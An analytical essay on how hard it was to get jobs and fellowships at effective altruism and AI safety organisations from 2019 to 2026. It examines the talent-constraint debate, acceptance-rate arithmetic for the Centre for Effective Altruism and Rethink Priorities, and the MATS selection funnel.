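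Another commenter quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who had thought "talent-constrained" referred to highly qualified people applying to effective altruist organisations. Alexander acknowledged that it might instead mean that the world needed more malaria vaccine scientists, AI programmers and researchers on lab-grown meat. Muehlhauser replied that it meant those things too, and that it was a big problem if many people had not realised this.

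Part of the trouble was that people used "talent-constrained" to describe different conditions. Under a working definition from 80,000 Hours, a talent-constrained organisation typically gains more from a new employee's work than it would from that person's donations. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* quotes a stricter example from a glossary of the movement's ideas: an organisation with $5 million a year that has tried to hire for a year and found nobody suitable.

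EA applicant's last-stage rejections count against the stricter version, at least for those jobs, because the employers apparently had more than one suitable candidate. The rejections don't count against the looser version, because an employer may value either of two excellent finalists more than any donation that person could make, but have only one position to fill.

The idea that particular skills were scarce fits the rejections well. EA applicants had mostly tried for research and general management posts, where many young graduates could plausibly compete. An employer could have hundreds of these applicants and still have nobody who understood government. But the rejection counts don't show which skills employers lacked. Testing the idea would require counts of suitable applicants and unfilled posts for each kind of job.

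*Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply* (January 2019) observed that programming jobs at organisations working directly on the movement's problems stayed open for a long time, although the movement had many programmers. In an email survey of 40 people, mostly engineers, 30% were interested in moving to something more valuable and another 40% were potentially interested. The survey does not prove that suitable programmers were available, because people who say they are interested may not apply, accept the pay or have the right experience. But it suggests that "programming" was too broad a description of what employers lacked.

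### Pay and experience

Jon Behar argued in May 2019 that the movement should analyse its hiring problems as labour economists would. Employers who pay less than people can earn elsewhere should expect a shortage of workers. Behar therefore proposed calling an organisation talent-constrained only if it offered competitive pay and still had trouble hiring the people it needed.

Low pay is likely to put off experienced managers more than new graduates. A manager may have to give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and may have children and a mortgage, while a graduate gives up much less and may care more about the status of the job or about working with like-minded people. Low salaries should therefore produce many junior applicants and few senior ones, which is roughly what people were reporting. Leaders of effective altruist organisations had said in a 2018 survey that they most lacked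 experience in areas such as government, AI, operations and management, while EA applicant and others with good degrees could not get hired.

Behar gave the example of someone who could earn $75,000 at another charity or $150,000 at a company, and suggested offering about $100,000. That would easily beat the other charity's offer and might attract people who would accept a $50,000 pay cut but not a $75,000 one. By the same reasoning, employers could pay less for junior posts with hundreds of good applicants, though they might then lose people who can't afford to take the jobs.

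No one had the data to check how much of the shortage was due to pay. Behar suspected that effective altruist organisations paid less than comparable charities and proposed a survey to compare their salaries with those of other employers. Acceptance rates can't show how much pay contributed, because people put off by low salaries don't apply. A better test would be to advertise similar senior posts at different salaries and compare how many applicants meet the hiring standard.

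### Knowing the right people

Raemon, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong, had a different explanation for why capable people were failing to find work. In *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)*, posted on 28 February, Raemon argued that new projects had neither the money nor the time for a long hiring process, so founders started working with people they knew. They needed someone to build a website, handle the taxes or sit on the board, and being reasonably competent was often enough, so newcomers missed out mainly because they did not know the founders.

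Raemon, for example, joined LessWrong when the team was just two people, who already had a good sense of Raemon's abilities. The team had since grown to five. Open Philanthropy had referred Gertler to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Gertler would not have applied for most of the roles without such referrals. Most of Open Philanthropy's best performers in 2018 also came through its existing networks.

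But better connections alone could not have found work for everyone. When a reader pressed for numbers, Raemon guessed offhand that 5 to 30 organisations were hiring a total of 5 to 100 people a year. The reader concluded that this rate of hiring could hardly support thousands of newcomers. Raemon had already said this, but thought the network could take in more people than it did, and that each successful project would make room for others.

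The published rounds are a poor test of this theory because they cover only people who answered an advertisement, and Raemon was describing jobs that were often not advertised. If founders filled half of all new posts through friends, the acceptance rates for advertised jobs would look the same. Testing the theory would require asking everyone hired in a given year how they got the job.

### Work without a post

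Other writers thought the movement had too few jobs for the people it attracted. On 6 March, *What to do with people?* (Kulveit, 2019) discussed a remark by the grantmaker Nick Beckstead that the community had no "scalable use of a lot of people". Beckstead contrasted the community with Teach for America, which can train large numbers of graduates for one well-defined job in schools.

Kulveit imagined several hundred people with elite educations, good analytical skills and little practical experience. Each works out which career would do the most good, and they all reach the same answer and apply to be research analysts at Open Philanthropy. Meanwhile, organisations still can't fill specialised roles, and plenty of useful work goes undone. Kulveit proposed breaking big problems into smaller ones and letting more people take responsibility for a part. For example, a general careers adviser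 could send a student to a service for choosing thesis topics, which could then send the student to a specialist coach, so that one small organisation wouldn't have to try to advise everybody. Kulveit guessed that such a system could help about 100 times as many people as an organisation that concentrated on a select few.

According to Kulveit, applicants for some jobs collectively spent years of work competing for them. The Charity Science estimates make this plausible. At about six hours per applicant before any trial, a round would need roughly 320 applicants to use up a working year of 2,000 hours, and fewer if its tests were as long as Open Philanthropy's. It is much less certain that applicants would have achieved anything by putting the same effort into their own projects. Kulveit admitted that creating these structures took real intellectual work and that there were no ready-made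 recipes for it. Many of the suggestions, such as volunteering at events or studying how well they work, were also unpaid.

Three days later, EA person (2019) published *EA is vetting-constrained*, a post about funding for new projects. The author used a pseudonym to avoid putting project founders' funding at risk by criticising funders openly. The author argued that the movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people, and that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could have used the money to hire them. These organisations could not get grants, the author wrote, because funders had too few staff to vet projects, or check whether they were good enough. One start-up had approached four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and said at one point that it lacked the capacity to review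 the application properly.

*EA is vetting-constrained* also considered that funders might have reviewed these projects and found them too weak, and said that both explanations were probably partly true. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supports movement-building projects, replied that vetting had not been the problem there. The fund had received fewer applications than it expected and could have spent more time on them. It funded about a quarter, confidently rejected about half, and looked more closely at many of the remaining borderline applications without changing its mind. A year later, it still received only about 12 applications per round. Unless those projects were unusually large, funding all 12 would not have created jobs for hundreds of people.

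An Open Philanthropy grantmaker partly agreed with the post, saying that funders had already made some of the easy grants and that each new grant took more effort because the founders were inexperienced or the idea needed work. The grantmaker suspected lowering the bar would be bad for the world but did not explain why. Both replies came from funders judging their own decisions, so they could have been wrong about the projects they rejected. Still, the Meta Fund's small number of applications is hard to reconcile with a long queue of good projects, at least in movement building. Rejected job applicants can't tell us much about this, since most had applied to join an organisation, not start one.

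### Earning to give

Some people thought the rejections showed that the movement had lost interest too quickly in earning to give, which means taking a paid job, often a lucrative one, to donate part of the salary. Peter Hurford complained in the thread that effective altruists had made earning to give seem uncool, although almost anyone could do it and many organisations still needed money. In a comment on Kulveit's post, he called it a "pretty endlessly scalable use of people" and said that someone who couldn't get a job in the movement would do much better to donate than to feel dejected.

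Kulveit doubted that there was endless room for more donations, and asked how much more useful work would happen if Open Philanthropy had another $1 billion. Earning to give also suits some people better than others. Kulveit thought that philosophy researchers in Prague, who might earn as little as £1,100 a month, should almost certainly not give up academia for it. Raemon added that the best-vetted charities could absorb only a few hundred million dollars a year. Hurford answered that GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, could probably use hundreds of millions or even billions.

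They were partly talking about different causes. A charity that hands out cash can use more money without finding many more specialists, whereas a research group may have money but nobody to hire. EA applicant had applied for work closer to the second kind, and had understood that it wasn't short of money. One commenter disagreed even about this kind of work, and claimed to know of five or ten new charities that could use donations to hire people immediately. Another replied that donors might have passed over those charities because they expected them to achieve little.

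Low acceptance rates strengthen the case for having earning to give as a fallback, since most applicants will need one. Whether it is better than getting the job depends on how much better the applicant is than the next candidate. Take someone who could donate $20,000 a year. If the next candidate would do the job equally well, taking it adds nothing for that employer, and the donation is worth more. If the next candidate's work would be worth $50,000 a year less, the job is the better choice. The employers that rejected EA applicant often said that somebody else was better, but they didn't say by how much.

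## Rates by role at the Centre for Effective Altruism and Rethink Priorities

The 2019 discussion relied heavily on individual applicants' stories. In 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism published its own hiring figures for 12 vacancies it recruited for between January 2021 and April 2022. A staff member at Rethink Priorities, which does research for foundations and policymakers, had described its hiring more briefly on the movement's forum in November 2021.

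The Centre nearly doubled its staff in 2021, and Rethink Priorities (2022) reported growing from around 15 people at the start of 2021 to around 40 by March 2022. Even so, each organisation received more than 50 applications per hire for most jobs.

### Seven core roles

The Centre's records covered 34 roles, but it left out 22, mostly because it was still recruiting or because a team had kept its own records. The reasons it gave account for 27 roles, so some roles presumably fell under more than one reason. It also left out five operations roles. This is unfortunate because Rethink Priorities' most competitive round was in operations.

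Seven of the remaining 12 were "core" roles, including a product manager, an events generalist and an executive assistant. The Centre usually publicised these widely and encouraged people to apply. They drew 54 applications each on average. After a first sift, the Centre invited 48% of the applicants, or about 26 people per role, to a first stage such as a screening interview or a trial task. More interviews followed, and sometimes a work trial. It originally gave these chances of success:

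| Applicants for core roles | Share the Centre eventually hired |
|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 2.4% |
| Invited to the first stage | 4.7% |
| Invited to the second stage | 9.5% |

The chance of getting the job roughly doubled at each step, but nine in ten people who reached the second stage were still unsuccessful. Most of them spent little time applying. The Centre estimated that people who reached the first stage spent an average of 1.9 hours on everything after the application form, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 4.6 hours. The form usually had only two questions that needed a written answer. The Centre kept the average down by giving the work trial, which took about 20 hours, only to the last few candidates. By comparison, one applicant to Open Philanthropy in 2018 spent 18 to 22 hours without reaching the end of the process.

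The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later analysed 492 applicants for eight roles, including several already discussed. Four of the roles began with a screening interview and four with a trial task. About 41% of those interviewed passed, compared with 24% of those who did the task. The figures for the first sift are inconsistent (360 out of 492 is 73%, but CEA gives 44%), so they are best disregarded.

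The application form also asked which of 11 things people had done in effective altruism, such as leading a local group or attending a conference. A statistical model using only these answers correctly identified 68% of the people who passed the first sift and 67% of those who failed it. With random guessing, the two percentages would add up to about 100. The answers therefore predicted moderately well who passed, although people who are active in the movement may also differ from other applicants in ways the form did not ask about.

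In its first analysis, the Centre listed unfamiliarity with effective altruism as one sign of an obviously weak application. An employer that requires such familiarity has far fewer suitable product managers to choose from than a technology company does.

### Which rounds to count

One reader could not reproduce the 2.4%. Seven core roles with 54 applications each make 378 applications, and the Centre had hired seven people, which gives 1.85%. The Centre had left one role out of its calculation because that round ended without a hire. Another round had produced two hires, so the total was still seven. The Centre agreed that 1.85% was more useful for judging how hard its jobs were to get.

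It described the 2.4% as the probability of being hired "conditional on clearing a hiring bar". But dropping the seventh role doesn't remove the applicants who fell short of the bar in the other six. The 2.4% is the chance of success in a round that ends with a hire, and applicants can't know beforehand whether a round will. The 4.7% has the same flaw, and falls to just under 4% with the seventh role included.

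If the Centre's seven hires were 2.4% of the applications for the six roles it filled, those roles had about 290 applications between them, or 49 each. That leaves about 85 for the unfilled role. By the same method, about 30 of those 85 reached the first stage. The Centre made no offer for this role, so nobody turned one down. A good candidate may have withdrawn earlier, or the Centre may have decided that it no longer needed the post. If neither happened, the Centre found nobody it wanted to hire, even though the role had far more applications than average.

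The other five vacancies were "expressions of interest" for jobs that the Centre might fill but was not actively recruiting for. It set a higher bar for these, publicised them much less and made applying as easy as possible. They drew 53 applications each, almost as many as the core roles, and led to no hires. The reader who had questioned the 2.4% wanted to include them, because people evidently wanted these jobs and did not get them. Including them would lower the acceptance rate to 1.1%.

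Ben West replied that the forms worked differently from ordinary applications. When the Centre opened a full round for a product manager, it wrote to everyone who had earlier expressed interest in such a job and, if they were still looking, moved them into the new round. Adding the forms to the applications would count these people twice for one job. But the Centre also invited 21% of the people who filled in the forms to a first stage, so reporting the forms separately, as it did, seems fairest. West came to think the Centre should have left the forms out, because they had confused readers more than they helped.

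The Centre's count of hires also understates how often applicants succeeded, because it includes only people who got the job they applied for. The Centre sometimes hired applicants for a different team, created new roles for them or referred them to other organisations.

### Pooled and averaged rates

To explain how it had combined its rounds, the Centre gave an example of two roles that each hire one person. Role A has 100 applicants and an acceptance rate of 1%, and role B has 10 applicants and a rate of 10%. Pooling the applications gives two hires from 110, or 1.8%. Averaging the two rates gives 5.5%.

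The pooled rate is the chance of success for an application picked at random, which most likely went to role A. The averaged rate gives role B as much weight as role A, although a tenth as many people applied for it. For k roles, where n₁ to nₖ are the numbers of applications and h₁ to hₖ the numbers of hires:

pooled rate = (h₁ + … + hₖ) / (n₁ + … + nₖ)

averaged rate = (h₁/n₁ + … + hₖ/nₖ) / k

If an employer hires one person for each role, the averaged rate is higher than the pooled rate unless every role draws the same number of applications. An employer that publishes the average rate across its rounds will therefore look easier to join than it is for most of its applicants.

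If we add a role C with 50 applicants and no hire, the pooled rate falls to 2 in 160, or 1.25%, and the averaged rate falls to 3.7%. Leaving role C out, as happened with the Centre's seventh role, would restore the higher rates. The Centre and its critic both preferred pooling and disagreed only about which rounds to include.

### The comparison with technology companies

The Centre made only one direct comparison with employers outside the movement, between its product manager round and hiring at technology companies that used Ashby, a recruiting platform. Those companies appeared to have a hiring rate of 4%, about twice the Centre's 1.9%, and the Centre concluded that it might be slightly more selective. The Centre's critic thought it was far more selective, whichever stage of hiring the comparison started from.

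The 4% was almost certainly a share of the people whom the companies had already chosen to speak to, though both took it to be a share of applications. The data first appeared in Rachitsky's (2022) newsletter *How to interview product managers*, which reported that companies hired one in every 23 candidates they talked to on average, or 4.3%. Ashby's chief executive added that only 13% of inbound applicants, people who apply without a referral or an approach from a recruiter, reached the first conversation. If they did as well as other candidates after that, about 0.6% of them got the job, less than a third of the Centre's 1.9%.

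The table compares the two processes by stage. The estimated number of applications at technology companies counts all 23 candidates as inbound, so the true number was probably lower.

| For each person hired | Centre's product manager | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 52 | about 175 |
| First interviews | 28 | 23 |
| Late-stage interviews | 7 | 5 |
| Offers | 1 | 2 |

The Centre rejected fewer people based on their applications than the technology companies did, and slightly more after meeting them. Of the people who had a first interview, the Centre hired 3.6% and the technology companies hired 4.3%. The technology companies still made offers to more than twice the share that the Centre did, because they made two offers for every one that a candidate accepted.

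The critic considered offers the better measure of how hard a job is to get. This is reasonable for a job seeker, since an offer is a success even if they decline it. But the number of offers also depends on how many people decline, because an employer whose first choice accepts has no reason to make a second offer, however good the runner-up is. West thought the Centre's applicants were more committed, and so more likely to accept, than candidates whom a recruiter had sent to a company they knew little about.

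All seven people to whom the Centre offered a core role accepted, and the critic read this as a sign that strong candidates had few other attractive offers. If each had a 50% chance of accepting, as in the Ashby figures, all seven would accept less than 1% of the time. But Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, which draws on a much larger set of employers, puts the acceptance rate at 82%, and at that rate all seven would accept about a quarter of the time. The Centre's record is therefore only weak evidence that its candidates lacked alternatives.

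The critic also compared the Centre with the consulting firm McKinsey, which by the critic's figures hired about 1% of applicants, and with Harvard, which admitted about 5%. Both comparisons support the claim that jobs at the Centre were hard to get.

Low acceptance rates became much more common elsewhere in the following years. In *Recruiter Productivity*, Perry (2026) analysed 109 million applications to employers that use Ashby. He found 121 applications per hire at the start of 2021, 319 at the end of 2024 and 291 in early 2026. The share of applications that led to an interview fell from about 7% or 8% in 2021 to 4.7% for business jobs and 3.6% for technical jobs by 2026. Recruiters told Ashby that automated tools were submitting more and more applications written by AI, and Axios (2026) reported that technology had made it easier both to apply and to screen people out.

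Over the same period, the share of interviewed candidates who received an offer rose above its 2021 level, so more applications did not mean tougher competition at every stage. If an effective altruist employer's acceptance rate fell from 2% to 0.8% between 2021 and 2026, it would only have matched the decline among Ashby's customers. That fall alone would not show that the movement had gained capable people.

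### Rethink Priorities' rounds

Rethink Priorities gave its account in response to a question from a student, who had just heard that organisations were hiring much more than in 2019 after long believing that these jobs were almost out of reach. That belief was common. In the movement's 2019 survey, a lack of job opportunities was the most common barrier to being more involved, cited by 32% of respondents.

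The Rethink Priorities staff member looked through the roles the organisation had recruited for since 2020 and saw no real trend in the number of applicants. Jobs outside management still regularly drew more than 60 applications for each offer, an offer rate of 1.7% or less. The most competitive round had been for an operations associate a few months earlier. Management posts consistently drew far fewer applicants. Research posts were harder to compare over time because the organisation had moved from hiring general researchers to hiring for particular subjects.

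The staff member also had the impression that the number of highly qualified applicants was rising for both research and operations roles. Nobody had measured this, but that number would be a better measure of a surplus than the total number of applications.

Remote work may account for some of the 60 applications. According to its careers page, Rethink Priorities has a fully remote staff in 15 countries and considers people in most places where they already have the right to work. Ashby's *The State of Startup Hiring* (2026) found that remote jobs at young companies drew significantly more applications than others. Remote work also meant that Rethink Priorities could hire people where they lived, including some who would have needed a visa to work at Open Philanthropy.

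Even so, 60 is not large by the standards of later years. The startups in Ashby's study received about 11 million applications and hired 32,000 people, mostly in 2025, or more than 340 applications per hire.

Rethink Priorities tells applicants that it usually has many highly qualified candidates but only enough time and money to advance a few at each stage. It says it most often rejects people, however competent, because their experience does not match its "highly specific needs". Like the employers who consoled EA applicant in 2019, it has reason to be kind to people it rejects. But if its explanation is accurate, it has plenty of able applicants and may still struggle to find one with the right background for a particular post.

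Rethink Priorities (2022) expected to hire 32 people that year, bringing its permanent staff to 58. Of the 31 new hires it had listed so far, eight were research assistants, including several recent graduates. Four were senior research managers: a philosophy professor, a neuroscientist who had worked on global health charities, a former research lead on tobacco policy, and a lawyer who had worked in the White House and advised technology companies.

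The organisation could evidently fill management posts even though few people applied for them. It didn't publish how many such posts it had advertised or how long they had stayed open, so the four appointments don't show whether the search was easy. Neither its list of new staff nor its careers page gives application numbers, so they also don't show whether its acceptance rate fell after 2021, as rates did at technology companies.

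### Where suitable people seem scarce

The Centre had an even lower rate in 2019, when 183 people applied to be its copyeditor and one got the job. The recruiter thought the advertisement had gone out too widely and had understated how much experience the job required. The Centre referred several other strong applicants to other organisations, and the recruiter suggested that one could see the success rate as 1 in 61, which would mean that three people found work through the round.

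Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, gives a similar rate for operations jobs at the fellowship. He says about 2% of applicants for these jobs succeed because so many people apply.

| Jobs | Applications for each hire | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, copyeditor (2019) | 183 | 0.5% |
| Rethink Priorities, outside management (2020–21) | more than 60 per offer | up to 1.7% |
| Centre, core roles (2021–22) | 54 | 1.9% |
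| MATS, operations | about 50 | about 2% |

Three of the four rates are close to 2%, although the jobs range from research to event planning. The rates don't show which of these employers had more good candidates than they could hire. The best evidence of that is from the copyeditor round, where the Centre thought several runners-up were good enough to recommend elsewhere. The product manager round had a similar rate to the Centre's other core roles, but none of its finalists had been a product manager before.

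The evidence on management roles is harder to interpret. Kidd thinks operations work such as finance, marketing and personnel often needs no special knowledge of AI safety, and expects employers to be more selective about leaders and specialists. Yet Rethink Priorities received far fewer applications for management posts, so its acceptance rate for them was probably higher. Both can be true if "selective" means setting a higher bar rather than rejecting a larger share of applicants.

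A job can have a higher acceptance rate than another even when it has fewer suitable applicants. Suppose an operations post draws 150 applicants, 15 of them suitable, and a management post draws 20, one of them suitable. With one hire each, the acceptance rates are 0.7% for operations and 5% for management. If the first choice drops out, the employer has 14 other suitable applicants for the operations post and none for the management post.

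Real management posts may not be like this. People who have never managed anyone may not apply, so a small group of applicants could include several good ones. We would need to know how many finalists each employer would have been content to hire for each role, and none of these employers has published that. Kidd's other remarks do suggest a shortage, however. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he said the neglected opportunity in field-building was to recruit "amplifiers", his term for people whose main strength is managing and supporting researchers.

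The supply of operations candidates may have grown since 2018, when leaders of effective altruist organisations named operations among the skills they most lacked. By late 2021, Rethink Priorities' most competitive hiring round was for operations, and it drew more highly qualified applicants than before. The most likely explanation is that people responded to the shortage, at least for junior posts. However, a surplus of applicants for operations associate jobs may not help an employer looking for a director of operations.

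A commenter on the Centre's data suggested that its jobs were very hard to get even for people with impressive résumés, but that it also struggled to attract people who had already done the same kind of work. West accepted that its applicants were young and often impressive for their age, but doubted that the Centre was unusual in preferring experience. If anything, he thought it was more open to beginners than most employers.

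The critic of the Centre's figures wondered whether low pay kept experienced product managers away. The critic also concluded from the data that if young people in the movement mostly lack experience, urging them to apply to its organisations straight away could be counterproductive, and advising them to build skills elsewhere first might be better. That advice fits the product manager round well, but it fits junior operations jobs less well, since an employer with many good applicants gains little from an even more experienced one.

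Some useful roles attracted almost no competition. The student who asked the question in 2021 helped run the effective altruism group at Georgia Tech, which had accepted everyone who wanted to be an organiser. Most members had never asked, and the group had three organisers and about 50 members. That ratio of 6% is not an acceptance rate, though someone in the thread had used ratios like it to estimate how hard it was to get a position.

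Paid technical work can have the same problem. Many people had told METR, which evaluates AI systems, that they wanted to work there. One of its staff offered to fly anyone out for an interview, whatever their work history, if they scored well on one of the tests METR gives to AI models, but nobody applied.

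## MATS: from one in three to about one in twenty

The MATS fellowship accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about one in twenty in the summers of 2025 and 2026. The rate fell because applications grew much faster than the number of places, which almost quadrupled over those four years.

Kidd, now the chief executive of MATS, recalled on Into AI Safety that it started as a pilot with five participants, including him. It is now a full-time programme of 10 to 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. Many of the mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Fellows receive a stipend, housing and meals, and most stay on for another six to twelve months with funding. In August 2026, MATS counted 631 alumni and said that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. That is a good reason to apply for someone who wants a permanent job in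 the field.

### Matching the rates to the rounds

The best-known figures come from Kidd, who said in an online discussion in late 2025 that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who applied at the first stage. Among people who completed every stage, he said, the rate was about 7%.

Kidd also gave a rate of about 15%, in a reply to a report by the research consultancy Arb. He did not say which round he meant, but the figure fits winter 2023–24, when MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. Acceptance rates for individual mentors in that round ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

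| Round | Applicants | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 94 | 31 fellows | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 fellows | 15% |
| Summer 2025, first stage | about 2,280 | 98 fellows | 4.3% |
| Summer 2025, every stage completed | 1,454 | 98 fellows | 6.7% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

The two approximate counts are calculated from Kidd's rates and the numbers of fellows in MATS's *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2025*. The figure of 1,454 comes from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and fits Kidd's 7%. His two figures for summer 2025 are therefore consistent and differ only in whom they count. MATS says in its advice to applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, a range that includes both figures.

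Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years and that MATS was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. By the counts above, first-stage applications rose about 24-fold between summer 2022 and summer 2025, while places roughly tripled. If MATS had still had only 31 places in 2025, it would have accepted 1.4% of applicants. Kidd has pointed out that people Harvard turns down can usually go to another good university, but he was not sure that AI safety, with perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, had enough second choices.

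Kidd cited the falling acceptance rate when arguing that MATS's standards had risen with every round. A critic in the same discussion replied that a more sought-after programme also attracts more people who are good at looking suitable, so they would expect the rate to fall if selection were getting worse. The critic is right that the rate doesn't show whether standards rose, because it doesn't measure how good the applicants were.

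### Who produced the 2026 figures

The summer 2026 figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May. The analyses name no author and are on a separate website from MATS's own, but somebody working at or for MATS almost certainly produced them. They use anonymised application records and mentors' evaluations, which an outsider would be unlikely to have, and they recommend changes to MATS's next selection round. An AI assistant seems to have done a good part of the work, since the text mentions errors caught "during the run" and notes saved to "project memory".

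The set is best treated as an internal working document. The main counts fit what MATS has said elsewhere, but the commentary sometimes contradicts the tables beside it.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Until 2026, individual streams did most of the reviewing. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. In summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally before passing them on. The counts are from MATS's analysis of the funnel.

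| Stage reached | People | Share of the stage before | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% | Language model |
| Applied to streams | 804 | 40% | Score from a language model |
| Work test or interview | 519 | 65% | Mentors |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% | Mentors |
| Offered a place | 126 | 67% | Mentors' rankings |

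Applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more research tracks. The first screen then removed 212 people.

In the second stage, a language model marked the remaining applications against written criteria. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, MATS combined the marks like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

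Half of the technical mark was for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. MATS then adjusted the research mark for relevance. People whose experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted kept the full mark, those from a neighbouring field kept 85% of it and those from a distant field kept 60%. Suppose two people get m for everything before this adjustment, but one has worked on AI safety and the other in a distant field. The first scores m overall and the second 0.8m.

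This stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other. A high score was the usual way through, but MATS also let some people advance by three other routes, according to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*

Applicants who advanced then applied to specific streams. Mentors gave many of them work tests or interviews and ranked the ones they wanted. All 189 people they ranked either got an offer or went on the waiting list.

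About two-thirds of the people who got no offer were therefore eliminated before the mentors' review, mostly because of a language model's marks. The waiting list of 63 may understate the surplus, because it includes only people whom mentors assessed. Some of the 1,187 people who passed the first screen and failed the second might have been just as good.

The analyses give different figures for how many people reached the third stage. The funnel has 804, the description of the process has about 600, and MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* lists two analyses based on 1,064. The 600 probably counts only people in the empirical track who advanced on their scores, since 638 of the 804 had chosen that track and a few may have advanced by other routes. The 1,064 is harder to explain. If it is correct, 53% rather than 40% of the people who passed the first screen reached the mentors, and 12%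 rather than 16% of those got an offer. The overall rate is 5.7% either way.

### One applicant, many streams

At the third stage, some people applied to one or two streams and others to more than 20, according to MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* Those who applied to more tended to have higher scores. After allowing for this, the analysis found that extra applications made little difference to an applicant's chances. The same may be true at SPAR.

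*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is an account by a fellow who got into the following round, in autumn 2026. The first form took two hours, two tests took another four, answering 14 questions for nine streams took 20 to 25 hours, and preparing for a single interview took ten. Eight streams rejected the fellow and the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer. Two other fellowships had already rejected the fellow. MATS counts this person in its funnel as one applicant and one offer, but counting each stream separately would give eight rejections and an acceptance rate of 11%.

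The fellow had no machine learning experience to put on a résumé, did badly on the coding test, and thought luck had played a part. This is only one case, but it makes it more plausible that the eight streams, or the two other fellowships, sometimes turn away people who would do well.

### Comparing the tracks

| Track | Chose it | Reached the mentors | Ranked | Offered a place | Offers as a share of those who chose it |
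|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

The offers in the table add up to 186, although MATS made only 126, because the tracks overlap. The last column is the percentage of people choosing each track who got an offer from any stream, even if it was in another track. The 2.2% for compute infrastructure is therefore not the acceptance rate for projects in that track.

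In the table, people who chose compute infrastructure had lower pass rates than those who chose the empirical track at every stage, and people who chose theory had higher pass rates only when mentors ranked applicants. The commentary beside the table, however, describes both tracks as having higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages.

We can avoid overlap by comparing the applicants who chose the empirical track with the 520 who did not. Mentors ranked similar shares of the two groups, 8.7% and 8.1%. But 73% of the ranked applicants in the first group got an offer, compared with 45% (19 of 42) in the second. If mentors in every track ranked only people they would have been happy to take, good applicants outside empirical research were more likely to miss out because there weren't enough places. However, 42 is a small sample, and streams may have differed in how many reserves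 they listed.

### How much the pool grew

MATS's records show 878 completed applications for winter 2024–25 and 2,210 (2,203 without duplicates) for summer 2026, 2.5 times as many in a year and a half.

The starting point makes the growth look faster than it was. Summer 2024 had drawn 1,184 applications, and winter 2026 drew 1,296, fewer than the 1,454 in summer 2025, so winter rounds may be less popular. From summer 2024 to summer 2026, the number of applications grew by 87%.

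Part of that increase may also come from a change in what MATS counts as a complete application. The 1,454 for summer 2025 appears to include only people who finished every stage. The 2,210 for summer 2026 includes people who failed the first screen, so it must include some who filled in only the first form. The comparable figure for summer 2025 is the total of about 2,280 first-stage applicants implied by Kidd's 4.3%. On that basis, the pool hardly changed between the two summers, and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7%, or to 5.4% if we count the 120 fellows in MATS's *Summer 2026* instead of the offers.

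MATS (2026) told applicants in January that it had also shortened the first form, and that most people needed one to two hours to complete it. Some applicants might have given up on a longer form.

It's unclear whether the newer applicants are better qualified. The commentary on the pool describes a growing share of people with only a bachelor's degree, but in the table that share falls from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% in summer 2026. The share at doctoral level drops from 28% to 8% in a single round. But the four education levels add up to only 75% for summer 2026, compared with about 100% for earlier rounds, so the drop may be due to missing data.

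### Returning applicants

Summer 2026 applicants who had applied to MATS before did much better than first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Of the 567 returning applicants, 15.2% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers. Returning applicants made up 26% of the pool and 46% of the people whom mentors ranked.

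The analysis puts most of this gap down to the early stages, but its own numbers point the other way. In the empirical track, 49% of returning applicants and 31% of first-timers reached the third stage, a ratio of 1.6. Mentors then ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants they saw and 14.6% of the first-timers, a ratio of 1.8. The two groups had almost the same average score by then, so mentors must have preferred the returning applicants for something the score did not capture. (These percentages rest on a count of 791 third-stage applicants in the empirical track, where the funnel has 638.)

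People who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again, and many will have gained experience or learned how to write a better application. Some may have been good enough all along, which would mean that earlier rounds rejected a fair number of good applicants. MATS did not record which round reapplicants had applied to before or how far they had got, so it can't separate these explanations.

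Totals across rounds also count repeat applicants more than once. MATS received 7,022 completed applications over the five rounds from summer 2024 to summer 2026, but from fewer people. Repeat applications are likely to become more common, because MATS moved to three rounds a year in 2026. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again, and for winter 2027 it let people who had applied earlier in 2026 reuse their answers. Someone with a 5.7% chance in each of three rounds would have a 16% chance of getting in at least once, if the results were independent.

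Summer 2026 is the latest round with a published acceptance rate. MATS lists the dates, tracks and mentors for autumn 2026, the first round under the new schedule, and for winter 2027, but gives no application total for either.

### AI-written applications

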